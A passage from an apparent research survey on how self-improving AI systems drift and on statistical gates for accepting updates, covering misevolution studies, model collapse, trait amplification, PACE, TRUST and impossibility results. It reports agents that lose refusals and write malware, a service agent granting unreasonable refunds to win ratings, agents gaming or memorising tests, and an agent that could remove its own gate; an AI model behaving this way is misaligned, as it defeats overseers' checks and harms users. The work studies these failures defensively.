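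The parallel with AI is imperfect, because small changes were only part of the problem. Many of the older devices had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because they performed poorly. The chain therefore lacked both a trustworthy starting version and a limit on total change. Congress had intended high-risk devices to go through a stricter procedure that requires clinical data, but a temporary exception from 1976 still covered 19 types of device in December 2012.

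Long chains are common in this system. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, a 2018 study, examined 77 meshes and found that they typically had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, though one had 165. Critics call the gradual movement away from the original device "predicate creep". *Left to Their Own Devices*, a 2010 paper, describes a test for identifying where a tumour came from, which FDA cleared as equivalent to software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders. That software had itself been judged equivalent to a kit that screens for illegal drugs. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database.

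FDA has guidance on cumulative change, but it applies to a manufacturer that modifies its own device. According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), which is not binding, the manufacturer should compare every modified version with the "original device", normally the version FDA most recently cleared, rather than only with the previous version. Once the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance, even if no single change would have required one. If it makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together. FDA was already recommending in the 1990s that manufacturers compare modified devices with the most recently cleared version.

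This is the fixed reference version rule, but it has a large gap. FDA can clear a device because it resembles a predicate, and each clearance creates a new "original device". So the rule limits drift from one clearance to the next, but not over a long series.

A law that Congress passed in December 2022 closes part of the gap. A manufacturer can now get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without a new application. But under the U.S. Code, only the version that FDA cleared or approved before the planned changes can serve as a predicate for another device. An AI company could likewise let routine updates go ahead under a plan, but never use an updated version as the standard for judging later ones.

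### Loops in which safety declined

Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI systems that improve themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied several such systems, including Absolute-Zero, a form of self-play on coding tasks. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each for 200 steps, each step a single update rather than a full round of improvement. Every ten updates, they gave the models 400 harmful requests and measured how often the answers were safe.

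Safety declined as training went on, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues conclude that the damage is cumulative, with each update contributing a little. The overall decline is better evidence that the damage accumulated than that it was spread across every update. Their curve through the measurements is smoothed, so it would look gradual even if a few updates caused most of the damage.

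The damage was hard to repair. After Absolute-Zero training, one of these models gave safe answers to 59.5% of the requests. A short course of safety training raised this to 62.75%, or 13 more safe answers out of 400, which was still below the model's original rate.

The largest decline was in a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that kept its weights and changed only its memory. The agent worked through 50 real software problems in three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it wrote working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%.

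This is a change of 45 points in three rounds, so it hardly counts as a series of small steps. It is also unclear how the change was spread over the rounds, because the measurements come only from before the first and after the last. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that finding cumulative harm requires examining the intermediate states as well as the final update. If the company's agent lost most of its refusals in one round, an ordinary step audit would catch it. If it lost them evenly, the drop would still have been 15 points per round, which 160 requests are enough to detect.

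In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a simulated customer-service agent store its past conversations and the ratings it received, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly became unsafe at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. With only ten requests per test, it is uncertain exactly how its behaviour changed over time, but the recorded refund makes a sudden cause plausible.

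A memory can therefore change an agent's behaviour abruptly after many harmless rounds, and a trend from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the change. But an auditor could read the entry that caused the problem and delete it.

Harmless-looking changes to an agent's structure can have a similar effect. Over 20 rounds, an automatic search improved how a group of AI agents worked together on coding tasks. The final design produced three solutions and chose among them, and someone who read it would probably have approved it. Yet refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection favoured the most detailed solution, and detailed malware is more harmful than a sketch of it.

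### Model collapse and repeated errors

The oldest worry about models that learn from their own output is model collapse, in which their text becomes less varied with each generation. In experiments from 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found repeated phrases within ten generations. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's text, so rare expressions can drop out by chance and be missing from the next generation's training data. According to the theory, such errors build up gradually but stay within limits if the original human-written text remains in the training data.

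Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a very different cause for the fast collapse in their own experiments. They used eight small models, each with 1 to 4 billion weights. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, and a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these texts to make the next generation. They measured variety by dividing the number of distinct four-word sequences by the total number of four-word sequences, so a score of 1 means no sequence occurs twice.

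A starting number called a seed determines the random draws by which a language model chooses each token. In the software that Liu and Han used, giving one seed to a whole batch of requests gives every request the same draws. Using the same seed in the next generation repeats them. The variety scores after three generations show what this does:

| Random draws | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
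| Shared by all requests, repeated every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by all requests, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Separate for each request, repeated every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Separate for each request, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

All of these chains began at 0.98 or higher. Only shared draws that came back every generation caused a rapid collapse.

A simplified model explains why. Suppose a token has probability *p* at some point in the text, and its random draw there is *x*, where a smaller number is luckier. The token then appears in a share

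*w* = exp(−*x*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

of the texts. For a token with a probability of 10% and a lucky draw of 0.1, this share is 41%. If training closes half the gap between *p* and *w*, the token's probability rises to 25%. With the same draw in the next generation, it rises to 50%, and then to 70%. With new draws each time, *w* is equal to *p* on average, so the probability wanders up and down without a preferred direction. Repeating the draws turned random error into a push that was always in the same direction and grew stronger as it went on.

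Every generation started from the original weights and drift still occurred, so restarting does not prevent drift by itself. The training text passed the error from one generation to the next. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, Liu and Han also trained each generation from the weights of the last, with separate draws for each request. After three generations, this chain's output was about as varied and fluent as the restarted chain's, and it remained stable until the fifth. Carrying the weights forward did no additional harm in this case, but the test covered only one small model over a few generations.

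With the repeated draws removed, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, but three became incoherent within three generations. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts, yet its variety score stayed near 1 because the nonsense differed from text to text. An acceptance gate that checked only for variety would have approved this model.

The same accident may have contributed to some earlier reports of collapse. Liu and Han found the pattern in the code of one published study, and in one iteration of its released data, three quarters of the texts appeared between 54 and 60 times each. They do not claim to know how much this affected the study's results. The finding suggests that overseers should look for anything that stays the same from round to round, including the seed, the prompts and the judge, since a fixed quirk in these could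 push every version the same way.

### Traits that faded or held steady

Loss of variety and loss of safety are different problems. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an unwanted trait grows when models learn from one another. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, a tendency to give harmful advice, superstitious optimism and a gloomy view of the company NVIDIA. Each model then wrote the training examples for the next, which again began as a fresh copy of the original.

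Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues compared every generation with the first model that had the trait. They counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above that first model's.

The trait usually weakened or stayed about the same. With 250 or 1,000 examples per generation, a mystical, emotional way of talking stayed roughly constant, and with enough data it lasted for at least 20 generations without growing. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of conversations, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

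The exceptions were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth generation. Roe and colleagues also took four cases where a trait had grown in conversational training and repeated them with different random seeds. When they kept the same first model, the growth returned in 5 of 10 attempts for flattery and in none of 10 for superstitious optimism. When they also retrained the first model, it never returned. Strong growth usually came with a loss of coherence. The most superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and an ordinary quality check would reject a model like that.

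These results suggest that plain imitation tends to lose a little of what it copies, which corresponds to a value of *a* below 1. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows an estimate of *a* in one case. The researchers trained models to favour owls and passed the preference on through lists of numbers, again using a fresh copy of the original model in each generation. The first models mentioned owls in every test answer. This fell to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten, so after the first drop, each generation lost about a tenth of what remained. The figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their first models produced plenty of usable data. A trait that disappears from the answers may also still be present inside the model.

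### Preference training

The result was different when the models learned from preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on two answers to the same request, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues always chose the latest model's answer over the original model's, to imitate users who prefer whatever is newest. They also trained each model from the previous model's weights instead of starting again.

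Under these conditions, superstitious optimism and the mystical way of talking grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying design they studied, because it was the only one in which a model became considerably more biased and still seemed to work. Real users might consistently prefer flattery or excessive optimism, and a company that kept training on their choices would push its model in that direction each time.

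When each round started from the original model, most of the growth disappeared. It remained only when training used a large amount of data and a learning rate that never fell, and even then it stopped after the second round.

The choice of reference model may partly explain the difference. DPO penalizes a model for moving too far from a reference model. In the continuing runs, the reference was the previous round's model, so it drifted too, much like the baseline of an acceptance gate that compares each candidate only with its predecessor. In the restarted runs, the reference was always the original model. Because the two sets of runs differed in both starting weights and reference model, the experiment does not show which of them stopped the growth. If fixing the reference model were enough, a company could keep the progress from earlier rounds, which it loses when it restarts.

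All these experiments are small. Roe and colleagues used 12 questions for each trait, short conversations and only two families of models. They also cite earlier work in which a political bias grew when GPT-2, a much older model, was trained on articles it had written. The results are more useful for deciding which loops deserve more attention than for predicting how quickly a leading model would drift.

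### Which loops drift

The clearest difference between the loops that drifted and those that didn't is selection. In plain imitation, nothing favours the examples in which a trait is strongest, so copying errors tend to gradually weaken it. Preference training rewards the same kind of answer in every round, and the service agent's ratings rewarded refunds in much the same way. Reusing a seed can also act as a kind of accidental selection, because it favours the same words in every generation.

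By this reasoning, letting a model filter its own training text for plausibility, as in the example, is more dangerous than the experiments on imitation suggest, because the filter selects text and each model that does the filtering inherits the bias of the previous one. None of the experiments tested this design directly. A company could test it by keeping version 0 as the filter in one series of rounds, letting each new version do the filtering in another, and comparing the results.

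Expert iteration also selects programs that pass tests, so much depends on what the tests reward. If programs that hide errors pass slightly more often than programs that report them, every round favours hiding errors. Steps accepted by an imperfect check can provably lower the true score. Hiding errors should spread only by chance if it makes no difference to the tests.

How changes add up also depends on what passes from one round to the next. A memory keeps every entry until somebody removes it. In a loop that restarts from the original weights, only the training data can carry a fault forward, and people can search that data or mix in human-written text. The company must retrain the model on all the accumulated data each round, but every version is then only one fine-tune away from version 0. This makes comparisons with a fixed reference version much easier to interpret than they would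 be after 50 fine-tunes in a row.

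## Statistical rules for accepting or rejecting a step

An acceptance gate can err by accepting a candidate that is unsafe or worse than its predecessor, which is a false acceptance, or by rejecting a real improvement. A gate that rejected every candidate would make no false acceptances, but the company would still have version 0 after 50 rounds. A useful gate limits false acceptances and still has enough power, meaning a good chance of accepting a candidate that is better.

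### Why a higher score is not enough

Most self-improving agents use a greedy gate, which runs the current and candidate versions on a set of test tasks and accepts the candidate if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one small dataset and believes whichever look good.

Chance alone can raise a score. Suppose version 30 and the candidate each solve any given task 75% of the time, and the gate uses 40 tasks. The candidate will still score higher about 45% of the time. If all 50 rounds produced candidates like this, a greedy gate would accept about 22 changes that improve nothing. Adding tasks would not lower that number, because one of two equal versions usually scores slightly higher. More tasks do help the gate reject worse candidates. A candidate that solves 72% of tasks outscores version 30 about one time in three on 40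 tasks, but only about one time in a thousand on 4,000.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent changed its instructions so that it would stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 test tasks, four scores rose and two fell, which lifted the average from 60.5% to 64.5%, and a greedy gate accepted the change. On 300 fresh tasks, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these tasks asked for the smallest and largest number of days off in a Martian year of a given length. The new version of the agent wrote a program that ignored incomplete weeks, and the mistake did not show up on the first example because that year was exactly two weeks long.

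Test tasks also lose their value with use, because the process that proposes candidates learns from the results. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues had an agent use the same 20 questions to find improvements and to test them. Its score on those questions rose by 24.4 points, but by round 10 its score on fresh questions was 2.2 points below where it had started. One accepted change stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix with its correct answer. The agent then answered that question correctly, but it also retrieved the stored entry for a question about a South Korean album, which pushed out a passage it needed. On the fresh questions, 13 answers got worse and none got better.

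Even a good test is likely to make a mistake if it is repeated enough times. If a gate has a 5% chance of accepting each of 50 harmful candidates, it has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of rejecting them all and a 92% chance of accepting at least one. On average, it will accept 2.5. A designer can limit the chance of error at each step, the chance of any error in the whole run, or the share of bad steps among those the gate accepts.

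### A limit for each step

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, limits the error at each step. It gives both versions the same tasks and ignores those that both solve or both fail. Like the earlier test for behavioural shifts, it then bets imaginary money. It starts with 1 unit and, on each remaining task, bets half of what it has that the candidate solved it. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it. The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first. If the candidate is no better, the money reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. Eight correct bets in a row are enough, and each wrong bet takes between one and two extra correct ones to make up.

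ZayxShawn tested the gate on agents built from very small Qwen models, which edited their own prompts to solve school mathematics problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. The greedy gate accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not improve results on fresh problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement, and needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find. The greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

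PACE is less able to detect small gains. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it would have gained 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average. Its power also depends on the size of each bet. If each bet stakes half the money, the money tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 55% of them will therefore usually fail, however many tasks the gate uses.

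The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so the 92% in the example remains possible. ZayxShawn offers no proof for the reuse of test tasks across rounds and relies on the experiments instead.

### A limit for the whole run

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for complex AI systems. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence and limits the chance that even one change accepted during the whole run is not an improvement.

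They do this with an error budget. If the run may have a 5% chance of error in total, test number *k* gets

α(*k*) = 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

This gives 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and 0.045% to the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, but each test is stricter than the last. A betting gate accepts when its money reaches 1/α, which is 40 for the first test, 2,200 for the tenth and 51,000 for the fiftieth. With PACE's bets, reaching these amounts would take 10, 19 and 27 wins in a row.

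A large improvement can still meet this standard, but a small one rarely will. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would accept a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons. The test accepts it 28.7% of the time at a fixed 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would accept it only 14.6% of the time at that second level.

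In simulations of 40 rounds, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance under the run-wide limit, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under a 5% limit on each test. Almost all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, since both rules accepted harmful changes extremely rarely. The run-wide limit also accepted fewer useful changes and needed more comparisons. When the largest available improvements were small, it accepted 0.32 improvements per run, compared with 1.30 under the per-test limit. If most bad candidates are merely useless, the extra protection may not justify the missed improvements and additional comparisons.

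They also used the gate in a short training run for an image classifier. The gate accepted the first candidate, which was 11.9 points better than its predecessor on 25,000 comparisons. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but this advantage disappeared in the comparisons, so the gate kept the predecessor. For this small classifier, 25,000 comparisons took about half a minute, but a coding agent can spend minutes on a single task.

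The guarantee holds only if the company finalises the candidate before drawing the test cases and keeps the evaluator, the test data and the budget record out of the candidate's reach, since an agent that could edit the gate might remove it. The company may draw new random samples from the same pool of tasks, but the guarantee then covers only that pool, so a candidate that had memorised the pool would count as a real improvement.

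### A limit on the share of bad steps

A company that accepts 20 changes may still be satisfied if one of them makes its system slightly worse. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, therefore limits the expected share of unacceptable changes among those it accepts. They call this share the false evolution rate. Statisticians have long used a similar standard, the false discovery rate, when testing thousands of hypotheses at once.

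A change is unacceptable if it lowers the true average score by at least a tolerated loss, ε. With Δ for the candidate's true score minus the predecessor's, the gate starts from the hypothesis that

Δ ≤ −ε,

and accepts the candidate only if the evidence against this is strong enough. It doesn't need proof that the candidate is better, only that it is not much worse, which takes less evidence.

TRUST measures the evidence with an e-value. This is the money from a series of bets against the hypothesis, starting from 1, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For each test task, *D* is the difference between the two versions' scores, from −1 to 1, and the gate rescales it to *Y* = (1 + *D*)/2. On a task with a simple pass or fail, *Y* is 1 if only the candidate passes, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if only the predecessor passes. The gate then multiplies the money by

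1 + η(*Y* − *u*)/*u*,

where η is the share of the money it bets and *u* is the highest average value of *Y* that it would expect from an unacceptable candidate.

Without any reuse of test tasks, *u* is (1 − ε)/2. TRUST corrects for reuse by setting

*u* = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ,

where ζ is the chance that the next task has appeared in an earlier test, and β is an allowance for how much such a task might flatter the candidate. A higher *u* makes every win worth less.

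The gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches 1/α. The level α comes from an error budget:

α = ρ × *B* × (*R* + 1).

*B* is the remaining budget, ρ is the share of it that the round may use, and *R* is the number of changes accepted so far. α also has an upper limit. The round uses α/(*R* + 1) of the budget whether or not the candidate passes. The factor *R* + 1 makes the gate less strict after each acceptance, because one bad change is a smaller share of many accepted changes than of a few.

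By default, every round gets an equal share of the remaining budget. Before the test, a language model reads the proposed change and the earlier results and can raise or lower that round's share. The guarantee does not depend on the model's judgement, because the total budget stays the same and the gate fixes α before the new results are available.

### One round by hand

Suppose the company uses TRUST for 30 rounds of changes to its coding agent's harness, with the settings from Gao and colleagues' main experiments. The total budget is 0.30, the tolerated loss ε is 0.10 (10 percentage points), and the allowance β is 0.01. Each round uses up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. It is now round 11, the gate has accepted three changes, and 180 of the 200 tasks have appeared in earlier tests.

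The first ten rounds each used 0.01 of the budget, which leaves 0.20 for 20 rounds. If the language model makes no adjustment, α = (1/20) × 0.20 × (3 + 1) = 0.04, and the money must reach 25.

The chance of drawing a used task is about 0.9 throughout the round, so *u* = 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.459. Suppose the candidate wins 8 tasks, loses 2 and ties on 30. TRUST splits its starting money equally among four strategies that bet different shares:

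| Share bet | Win | Tie | Loss | Final money per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.118 | × 1.009 | × 0.90 | 2.6 |
| 25% | × 1.295 | × 1.022 | × 0.75 | 8.6 |
| 50% | × 1.589 | × 1.045 | × 0.50 | 37.8 |
| 75% | × 1.884 | × 1.067 | × 0.25 | 69.4 |

The average is 29.6, which is above 25, so the gate accepts the candidate. The ties raise the average considerably, because a candidate that really was 10 points worse would probably have lost more tasks.

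With the same 8 wins and 2 losses, PACE would reject the candidate unless all eight wins came before the first loss. TRUST would also have rejected it in round 1. The money would have reached 49, since no task had been used before, but the threshold would have been 100. If the language model had rated the change as risky and halved its share of the budget in round 11, the threshold would have been 50, and the gate would have rejected the candidate then too.

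### Results and assumptions

Gao and colleagues tested the gates on HotpotQA and DROP, which are sets of questions about written passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. They used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran each of the six combinations five times for 30 rounds. The averages over the six combinations were:

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
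|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better of two versions | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% |

The middle column is stricter than TRUST's own standard, because it counts any accepted change that did not raise the score on 300 fresh tasks, even if the loss was tolerable. TRUST did much better than the greedy gate on this measure, but its final gain was only 1.2 points higher. The greedy gate accepted many bad changes but also many more good ones, and it ended ahead of TRUST in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate's scores were less stable, and its largest drop during a run averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

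The experiments favour gates designed to detect large improvements, because Gao and colleagues deliberately built weaknesses into the starting harness. One version of the harness told the agent to answer every question with the first title it saw. A well-developed product would offer few improvements of that size. In the same experiments, one version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes and the other accepted three in total across all its runs, even with a 50% limit on the chance of any error.

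TRUST's results depend heavily on its settings. On HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, it accepted no changes when the tolerated loss was zero. When the tolerated loss was 15 points, 58% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement. It is unclear whether the language model's adjustments help, because the final scores with and without them (44.9% and 43.8%) differ by less than the standard error of either score.

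The guarantee assumes that reused tasks do not make an unacceptable candidate look better than it is by more than β. With β = 0.01, a candidate that is 10 points worse must on average look at least 8 points worse on tasks from earlier tests. Gao and colleagues have no method for working out the right β from data. The bias can be much larger when the process that proposes candidates sees the correct answers, as with the agent that stored the Lady Gaga answer. A company can avoid this assumption by using fresh tasks, if it can get enough of them.

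The tolerated loss also makes drift possible again. A run could accept ten changes that each lower performance by 9 points and still have a false evolution rate of zero. Researchers who study updates to medical prediction software call this kind of decline "bio-creep". A company that used TRUST would therefore still need to compare each candidate with a fixed reference version.

### Gains and losses counted separately

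*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that measures the gain on failed tasks separately from the change on tasks that used to succeed, so that a higher average cannot obscure regressions. The gate treats any change it permits on successful tasks as a possible loss. If version 30 fails 20% of its tasks and the gate allows an average change of 5 points on the rest, the possible loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points overall. The gain on failed tasks has to exceed this possible loss by enough to cover measurement error.

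This rule eventually rejects every candidate as the system gets better. If the allowance for measurement error is another 5 points, even a candidate that fixed every failure could not pass once the current version fails fewer than about 9.5% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on the candidate's actual losses on previously successful tasks can accept further improvements. A gate may therefore stop accepting candidates because of its rule, even though the system could still improve.

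### A gate based on drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine a drift index with fixed constraints. The index compares each new answer with the initial version's answer in four ways:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

Each part is a distance, and "distribution" refers to how a series of recent answers has shifted. The weights and the threshold of 0.44 come from a small calibration set that people had labelled for drift. If the four distances were 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the index would be 0.37 and the process could continue. The process stops if the index passes the threshold, the risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or an answer satisfies none of the constraints, which include valid code and no invented facts.

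In tests of up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics, with no constraint violations. On questions that test truthfulness, quality rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, and there were 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

The evidence that the safeguards caused these results is weak, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without them. The paper also gives the share of tasks on which the process stabilized as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Each cycle only prompted the model to revise its answer and never changed its weights, so it is unclear how the method would handle a lasting change to a model.

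The constraints are also less strict than they sound. If an answer violates some of them, the process notes the violations in the next prompt and continues. This is how it could produce 170 violations. Like KL divergence, the drift index could change more in response to a harmless change of format than to a single line that hides an error.

### Rare and severe harms

Most of these gates protect an average task score. If the coding agent deletes a customer's database in one of 10,000 tasks, its score falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, and fixing a few ordinary bugs would more than make up for that. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses, and Zhang and colleagues say higher-stakes changes need stronger gates than their rule about pass rates. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly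 finds that evaluations of systems that reuse their own improvement methods focus more on gains in ability than on whether constraints still hold.

Running the same gates on more tasks is not a realistic solution. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of comparisons that is always sufficient for one of their tests:

*n* = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Here μ is the true difference in average score, α is the permitted chance of false acceptance, and β is the chance of missing a real improvement. With α = 5% and β = 20%, *n* is about 18/μ². This means 1,800 comparisons for a difference of 10 points, 180,000 for one point, and 1.8 billion for 0.01 points. Counting a deleted database as 1,000 failed tasks would not solve the problem either, because the gate would have to rescale all scores to between 0 and 1, making ordinary differences 1,000 times smaller.

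Counting the harm directly takes much less testing. If an agent deletes a database with probability *r* per task, the chance of *n* tasks without a deletion is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tasks without a single deletion, or 1.5 million tasks over 50 rounds. If it wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any step over all 50 rounds, it can allow a 0.1% chance per round, which takes about 69,000 tasks each time and 3.5 million in total.

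Such a gate would also reject many safe candidates. A candidate with a true deletion rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the allowed rate, has about a 26% chance of deleting at least one database in 30,000 tasks.

Comparing the candidate with its predecessor takes even more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the company would need about 185,000 tasks from each version. For rare harms, checking each version against the same fixed limit therefore takes fewer tasks than checking for a change between versions.

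The most practical way to reduce these numbers is to test the situations in which the harm is likely. Suppose an agent would delete a database only when it has full access and an ambiguous instruction, and that these conditions occur together in one of every 200 tasks. If the company recreates that situation 149 times without a deletion, it can be 95% confident that the agent deletes the database in fewer than 2% of such cases, which means fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks overall. These 149 tests replace 30,000 ordinary tasks, but only if the company has found all the dangerous situations, knows how often they occur, and has a test that the agent treats like real work.

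A gate for severe harms would also need a reliable way to recognise them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people will have to check about 30 false alarms for every 30,000 harmless answers. If it misses a fifth of real cases, the company needs 37,500 answers instead of 30,000, with no real case among those flagged, to reach the same conclusion. A deleted database is easy to detect automatically, but there may be no reliable judge for deception or a hidden backdoor, in which case a larger sample does not help.

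## What an automatic check cannot guarantee

Statistical gates limit how often a company accepts a bad step but don't rule it out. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else across all possible candidates. Their main theorems have computer-checked proofs.

The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program is good if, when started on a certain input, it eventually stops and prints 1. Otherwise it is bad. Version 0 prints 0, so any good program would be an improvement on it. Now suppose that someone has a perfect gate, G, which always finishes and approves a candidate exactly when it is an improvement. An adversary could write a candidate, *q*, that does the following:

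1. It runs G to find out whether G would approve *q* as a replacement for version 0.
2. If G approves, *q* prints 0.
3. If G rejects, *q* prints 1.

If G approves *q*, then *q* is bad and G has made a false acceptance. If G rejects *q*, then *q* is good and G has rejected a real improvement. G is wrong either way, so a perfect gate cannot exist. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that programs like *q*, which refer to their own code, exist. The argument also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one program can score higher than another.

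The conclusion is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can reliably answer interesting questions about the behaviour of all other programs. Moser and colleagues add a specific candidate that defeats the gate, and they show that several obvious repairs fail. Letting the gate make random choices, and requiring it to be right at least two thirds of the time, fails because a program could work through all the possible random choices and pick the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. Even the easier task of finding one improvement in an endless list of proposals that contains at least one is impossible in general.

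### What a time limit restores

The proof depends on programs that can run for any length of time. Suppose instead that a program counts as good only if it prints 1 within *T* steps, and that the gate considers a finite list of candidates, each produced within a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate for *T* steps and pick the first that scores higher than the current version. This always finishes, picks only candidates that raise the score, and finds an improvement if the list contains one.

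The adversary's trick no longer works. *q* has to run the whole gate to decide what to print, and this takes more than *T* steps because the gate itself runs candidates for up to *T* steps. So *q* runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate rightly rejects it.

But the guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions in which this measured score rises at every step while the true score, which ignores time, falls. There are 2*k* tasks. Version *i* solves *i* of them in time, solves 2*k* − 2*i* too slowly to count, and fails the remaining *i*. With *k* = 3, there are six tasks:

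| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each round makes one slow solution fast and loses another. A gate that uses the measured score accepts every step. After *k* rounds, that score has risen from 0 to *k*, while the true score has fallen from 2*k* to *k*. None of the versions contains a copy of the gate or tries to deceive it.

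Comparing each version with a fixed reference version would not reveal the problem if the company kept the same time limit, because version 3 beats version 0 by three tasks to none. A regression test would not reveal it either, because no version loses a task that its predecessor solved in time. The company's coding agent could develop a similar problem if each test task had a ten-minute limit. An agent that became quicker at small repairs but gave up on long ones would score higher, although many customers would wait an hour for a difficult repair. Anything else that a test does not measure could decline in the same way.

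Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. An extra test with six times the limit after every ten rounds would add at most 60% to the computation spent on testing, whereas using the longer limit every time could multiply it by six. The longer test would still miss failures that appear only beyond its own limit. It is also unknown how fast the true score can fall if the process that proposes candidates adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

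### Accepting only what is proved

A gate can avoid false acceptances by demanding a proof that each change is beneficial, as the Gödel machine does. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) starts the machine with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its surroundings, and its goal. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for a rewrite together with a proof. The proof has to show that switching to the rewrite now is worth more than carrying on as before. Carrying on would include looking for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for one.

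Such a proof doesn't always require difficult calculations. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a frequently used part of the program and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact gain.

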